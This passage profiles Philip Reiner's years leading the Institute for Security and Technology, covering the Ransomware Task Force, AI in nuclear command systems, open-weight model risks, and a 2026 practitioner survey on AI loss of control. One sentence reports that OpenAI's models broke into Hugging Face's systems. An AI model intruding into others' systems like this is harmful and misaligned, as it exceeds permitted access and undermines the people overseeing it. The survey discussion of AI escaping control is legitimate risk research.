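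The work had already broadened. Nearly two thirds of the organisation's programme spending in 2020 went to internet security, mainly to a coalition against attacks that flood websites with traffic. A project with CNAS studied digital threats to democracy. Nuclear work was the smallest of the three programmes in the filing.

According to the announcement, T4GS had asked partners in industry, government and civil society in 2019 what they needed from it. They wanted more trusted places to meet, experts beyond the usual circle, and someone to carry ideas through to implementation. The Institute for Security and Technology did not publish how many people it consulted or their replies. T4GS was already trying to offer the first two things. The third was harder to provide, given that the Grand Challenge had apparently failed and CATALINK was still a design.

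The new structure had three parts. The Policy Lab would produce research and recommendations, the Tech Works would build prototypes, and the Network for Global Security would maintain the contacts both depended on. CATALINK fitted best in the Tech Works. The organization had six employees in 2020, so the three parts can't have been departments in the usual sense.

On 6 August, IST announced its first Strategic Advisory Board, which was to advise on long-term trends. A separate governing board, under Michael McNerney, oversaw the organisation. The best-known member of the advisory board was probably Joseph Votel, a retired general who had led US Central Command. Sarah Sewall, a former under secretary of state, also joined, as did Eliot Cohen, the dean of the school where Reiner had taken his master's degree. The other members were William Jeffrey, the head of the research institute SRI International;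 Bruce McConnell, the interim president of the EastWest Institute; and Hellman and DeWitt, both from the T4GS years.

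## Chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, 2020 to 2026

Reiner's first big project at the renamed institute was about ransomware. AI has since taken up a growing share of his public statements and IST's work.

### The Ransomware Task Force

Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files, and often steal them too, then demand payment. In early 2021 IST formed the Ransomware Task Force, which brought together more than 60 people from technology and security companies, government agencies, universities and nonprofits to work out a response. Microsoft, Rapid7 and Palo Alto Networks took part. Reiner was the task force's executive director. Megan Stifel, who co-chaired one of its working groups, later joined IST and is now its chief operating officer.

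The task force published 48 recommendations at the end of April 2021. The main ones were:

- The White House should run a national campaign against ransomware, and governments should jointly put pressure on countries that shelter the gangs.
- Victims should have to report ransom payments and consider alternatives before paying. Governments should set up funds to help them recover.
- Governments and industry should agree on one clear guide to preparing for an attack.
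- Regulators should enforce money-laundering rules on cryptocurrency exchanges, through which most ransoms pass.

The members could not agree on whether to ban ransom payments.

Governments adopted a fair amount of this. In October 2021 the White House convened more than 30 countries in what became the Counter Ransomware Initiative. In 2025 IST took part in the initiative's meetings for the fourth year running, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Congress created a cyber response and recovery fund in 2021, and in 2022 it ordered the cybersecurity agency CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure operators to report ransom payments within 24 hours.

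The 2022 law also set up the Joint Ransomware Task Force, a US government body led by CISA and the FBI. IST's report had recommended creating such a body, but IST does not run it, and it is separate from IST's own similarly named group.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) credits its task force with enabling governments to reduce the harm of ransomware. That is hard to verify because criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line, about a week after the task force's report came out, and Washington would surely have acted without the report. The report probably mattered most because it gave officials a plan when they suddenly needed one.

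### AI in nuclear command

Reiner began publishing his views on AI in nuclear command systems (NC3) before the renaming. In the summer of 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand", an automated system that would launch a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. That November, Reiner and his colleague Alexa Wehsener published *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* in War on the Rocks. The Institute for Security and Technology summarises it as a case for a more nuanced discussion. In April 2020, Reiner, Wehsener and M. Nina Miller wrote an article for C4ISRNET on machine learning and the importance of credible NC3.

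He explained his position in more detail in his October 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. He complained that people discuss "AI" and "nuclear command" as if each were one thing, when American NC3 has more than 200 subsystems. He thought machine learning could improve a significant number of them, and gave signal modulation as an example. He had seen no sign that the United States was moving towards automating launch decisions, but was less sure about Russia and China.

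His interest in better NC3 rests on an argument he admits is counterintuitive. If a state trusts its command system to survive an attack and work afterwards, it has less reason to fire early and can manage with fewer warheads. He believes this helped make possible the large reductions at the end of the Cold War. On this view, a tool that makes the system more reliable makes everyone safer, including the other side.

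He also cited competition with China, saying it would be almost irresponsible for the United States not to explore these tools if China is adopting them and Washington can't tell how far it has got. This argument is in tension with the rest of the interview, in which he described the security dilemma, where the steps each state takes to protect itself leave all of them less safe. The only way out he offered was more dialogue between governments.

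Reiner sorted the dangers into three levels:

- **Tactical.** Someone tampers with a model, or it simply makes errors, and it gives its operators false information. In a system that nobody fully understands, the fault may be very hard to find.
- **Operational.** Signal, decision and action follow each other so closely that nobody has time to stop and check. Accidents are likely in any system built this way, and a model whose workings are opaque adds more ways for them to happen.
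- **Strategic.** Deterrence depends on each side believing that the other's systems do what it claims. If neither can judge how the other's AI behaves, that confidence weakens.

He acknowledged the main objection, that developers haven't solved these problems and the military advantage is small, so the benefits do not outweigh the risks. He added that others strongly disagree, and he did not clearly take a side.

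National security practitioners have since made the objection in more detail. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them for IST, and 42 answered an optional section on nuclear weapons. Half of those 42 were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into NC3, 21 percent viewed it positively, and the rest were neutral or mixed. Several thought that traceable, deterministic models might become trustworthy but generative ones could not, because an operator would have to check everything a language model produced and would not have time to do so in a nuclear crisis.

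Reiner's focus on subsystems partly answers this, because software that cleans up a radar signal is very different from a machine that decides on war. But the respondents' top fears, at 62 percent each, were a mistaken AI-assisted warning or recommendation, and people trusting the machine too readily under time pressure. Both can happen in a subsystem while a human still makes the final decision. So the rule that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which 96 percent of the full sample supported, doesn't cover the failures the nuclear group feared most.

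By 2026 Reiner was making much the same point. In the foreword to the survey, he and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote that policy keeps AI away from launch decisions while AI spreads through sensing, warning and decision support. They called this a distinction to watch closely. Reiner continued this work in a 2025 talk and a September 2026 paper with Ankit Panda. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, he also interviewed Panda in November 2025 about Panda's book on nuclear competition between the United States, China and Russia.

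### Wider access to AI models

IST staff and outside contributors have also studied how risk changes as developers give more people access to their models. At one end of the range, only the developer can use the model. In the middle, outsiders can send it questions but can't inspect or alter it. Open-weight models are at the other end, and anyone can download, run and change their trained parameters.

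The first report, published in December 2023, compared these levels of access against several kinds of harm and concluded that most of the risks, including malicious use and failure to comply with the law, grow with access. The pattern for bias was less simple. The risk of misuse grows with access because a company can block a user who asks its hosted model for help with a crime, but it can't recall a downloaded copy, and the new owner can train the safeguards away.

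The report relied on expert judgement rather than measurements of harm, and it concentrated on the risks of openness because the Institute for Security and Technology considered the benefits generally well understood. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means the report can't show whether openness is bad on balance. Supporters of open-weight models argue that outside researchers can examine them properly, that small companies and poorer countries can build on them, and that users don't have to depend on a few firms. They also argue that the risks should be compared with what a criminal could already do with a search engine or a closed model.

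A later IST report, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, examined where safeguards against malicious use could be added during a model's development and deployment.

These reports are not evidence of Reiner's own opinion on open-weight models. IST takes no institutional positions, and its authors speak for themselves.

### Reiner on AI policy, 2025 and 2026

Reiner's letter in the 2025 annual report describes a crisis exercise in the Rocky Mountains that July, where IST brought together leaders from AI companies and former senior officials. It went badly. The industry people expected the officials to know how to use powerful AI tools decisively. The officials replied that industry had the expertise and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy. Reiner wrote that the exercise had convinced him that existing playbooks had not kept up with technology and that IST should help write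 new ones. His account is candid, but it also supports the case for IST, whose purpose is to connect these two groups.

In the same letter he singled out the SL5 Task Force, a project to protect AI companies' unpublished model weights from theft. RAND, a research institute, had proposed five levels of security in 2024. The fifth would withstand the most capable state attackers, and no company had reached it. IST gathered more than 100 participants from AI companies, government and data centre operators, and by the end of 2025 they had drafted a standard with 43 controls. It covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and supply chains, and focuses on investments that companies must begin early to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029.

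On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Among other things, it gave national security agencies early access to the most advanced models and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Reiner welcomed it in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026) as Washington's first step in a while towards more trustworthy AI. He compared safety checks to the brakes on a racing car: "Brakes don't just slow you down, they enable you to go faster." He also said nobody should have been surprised by tools like Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model, because people in the field had expected them for years.

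His senior colleagues were much more critical on the same page. Stifel called the order a missed opportunity, because early access doesn't help organisations that lack the staff to fix their software. Nicholas Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, objected that it put the clearinghouse under the Treasury, which has little expertise in AI or cybersecurity. Their comments were more useful than Reiner's because they dealt with how the order would work. His was closer to encouragement, perhaps because IST hoped to influence what came next.

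### The AI and national security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced the survey in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (October 2025), with the Future of Life Institute as funder and partner. IST invited 350 people through professional contacts and their recommendations, and 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in an interview. IST offered each respondent $150. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87 percent had worked in the US government. The Forecasting Research Institute helped design the survey, and two of its staff were among the authors.

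| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| When will AI match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median best guess 2032; 80 percent said by 2035 |
| When will AI far surpass humans in all domains? | Median 2038; twenty respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; middle half of answers from 15 to 75 percent |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher |
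| How much risk of catastrophe is acceptable for AI leadership? | 35 percent said below 1 percent; 24 percent were too uncertain to say |
| Should the US pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | 61 percent yes, 10 percent no |

Answers on loss of control varied widely, so the median does not show how much respondents disagreed. Only 10 percent wanted to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

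In their foreword, Reiner and Shanahan wrote that AI companies face more uncertainty than they have publicly admitted, and urged them to invest in testing instead of pouring resources into the race for more capable models. They told the government to reorganise around AI, which it now tends to treat as another thing to buy. The respondents' comments support the point about testing, since many said that officials had no independent way to check a company's claims about its model.

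The foreword is less reliable on the numbers. Reiner and Shanahan wrote that a majority of respondents already put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority was 61 percent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is under a third of the full sample. Reiner and Shanahan also wrote that IST had chosen the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction. But a larger sample doesn't correct for who agrees to take part, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that their sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The foreword's "tilt toward caution" rests on a difference of about three people, with 32 percent leaning towards safety and 29 percent towards speed.

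Other IST statements were more inaccurate. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave. Tkeshelashvili described respondents at the launch as "very confident" that it would happen, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That overstated their median estimate of one in three, which is alarming in itself.

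Press coverage of the result was more careful. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) led with the finding that most respondents put the chance of losing control at 10 percent or more, which the survey supports. Cybersecurity Dive called the survey a high-quality snapshot of the views behind AI policy debates and gave more attention to the government's dependence on industry.

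The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Officials might well give higher estimates today.

### Two new centres

On 10 September 2026 IST announced two centres. The Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability is named after the two former cabinet secretaries who inspired IST's early work. It took over the projects on AI in NC3 and on the CATALINK crisis hotline. It also works on competition with China and holds talks with Chinese counterparts about AI risk. Steven Kelly, formerly of the FBI and the National Security Council staff, leads it. The Center for Advancing Cybersecurity, led by Leiserson, took over the Ransomware Task Force and projects to protect schools, water systems and hospitals.

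Reiner said the centres would let IST "double down" on earlier successes, and stressed that few policy think tanks are based in the Bay Area. The centres also give other people responsibility for the two subjects on which he built the organisation.

IST runs its remaining AI projects outside both centres. One of the newest, the Recursive Self-Improvement Initiative, concerns AI systems that can help build more capable successors. Its aim is to develop governance and oversight mechanisms for such models, according to *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, October 2026). IST still listed the initiative among its programmes on 1 December, in *Giving Tuesday 2026* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). It is too early to judge its results.

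The September announcements also gave different founding years for IST, 2020 in the press release of 2 September and 2017 in the one of 10 September. The legal organisation is older than either date. The 2020 date clearly refers to the renaming. The reason for 2017 is less obvious, though IST says its coalition against attacks that flood websites with traffic began that year.

### Size, funders and independence

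IST has grown a great deal since 2020, when its revenue was under $700,000. In June 2025 Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist, announced $3.2 million over two years for one IST project, UnDisruptable27, which helps hospitals and water utilities prepare for cyberattacks. That averages $1.6 million a year, more than twice IST's total revenue in 2020.

The companies that IST named as funders for 2025 include Meta, Microsoft, Mastercard, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security firm Zscaler. The German and Swiss foreign ministries also contributed, as did a Canadian government programme. Germany and Switzerland were already paying for work on CATALINK by 2022. The foundations include Hewlett, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which paid for the SL5 project. Some donors chose to stay anonymous.

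This creates an obvious conflict of interest. IST advises governments on AI and cybersecurity while taking money from companies that sell both, and Meta has released some of the best-known open-weight models. Respondents to IST's own survey warned that officials rely too heavily on industry for expertise. IST responds with a written policy that makes authors alone responsible for their conclusions, and it argues that working with all sides protects it from bias. A mix of funders reduces the influence of any one of them. In the survey foreword, Reiner and Shanahan named Meta among the companies they criticised for understating uncertainty, which suggests that corporate money doesn't prevent at least general criticism.

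A more specific concern is that the Future of Life Institute was campaigning on AI risk while funding a survey on how much of that risk officials would accept. In October 2025, the month IST announced the project, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the statement as a sign that different communities are converging on limits for AI, and credit it to the Future of Life Institute in a footnote. The funder's position is relevant to readers, though the funder is unlikely to have shaped the numbers, given the Forecasting Research Institute's involvement and the detailed account of methods.

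Reiner's main post remains chief executive of IST, and he has kept his Stanford affiliation.
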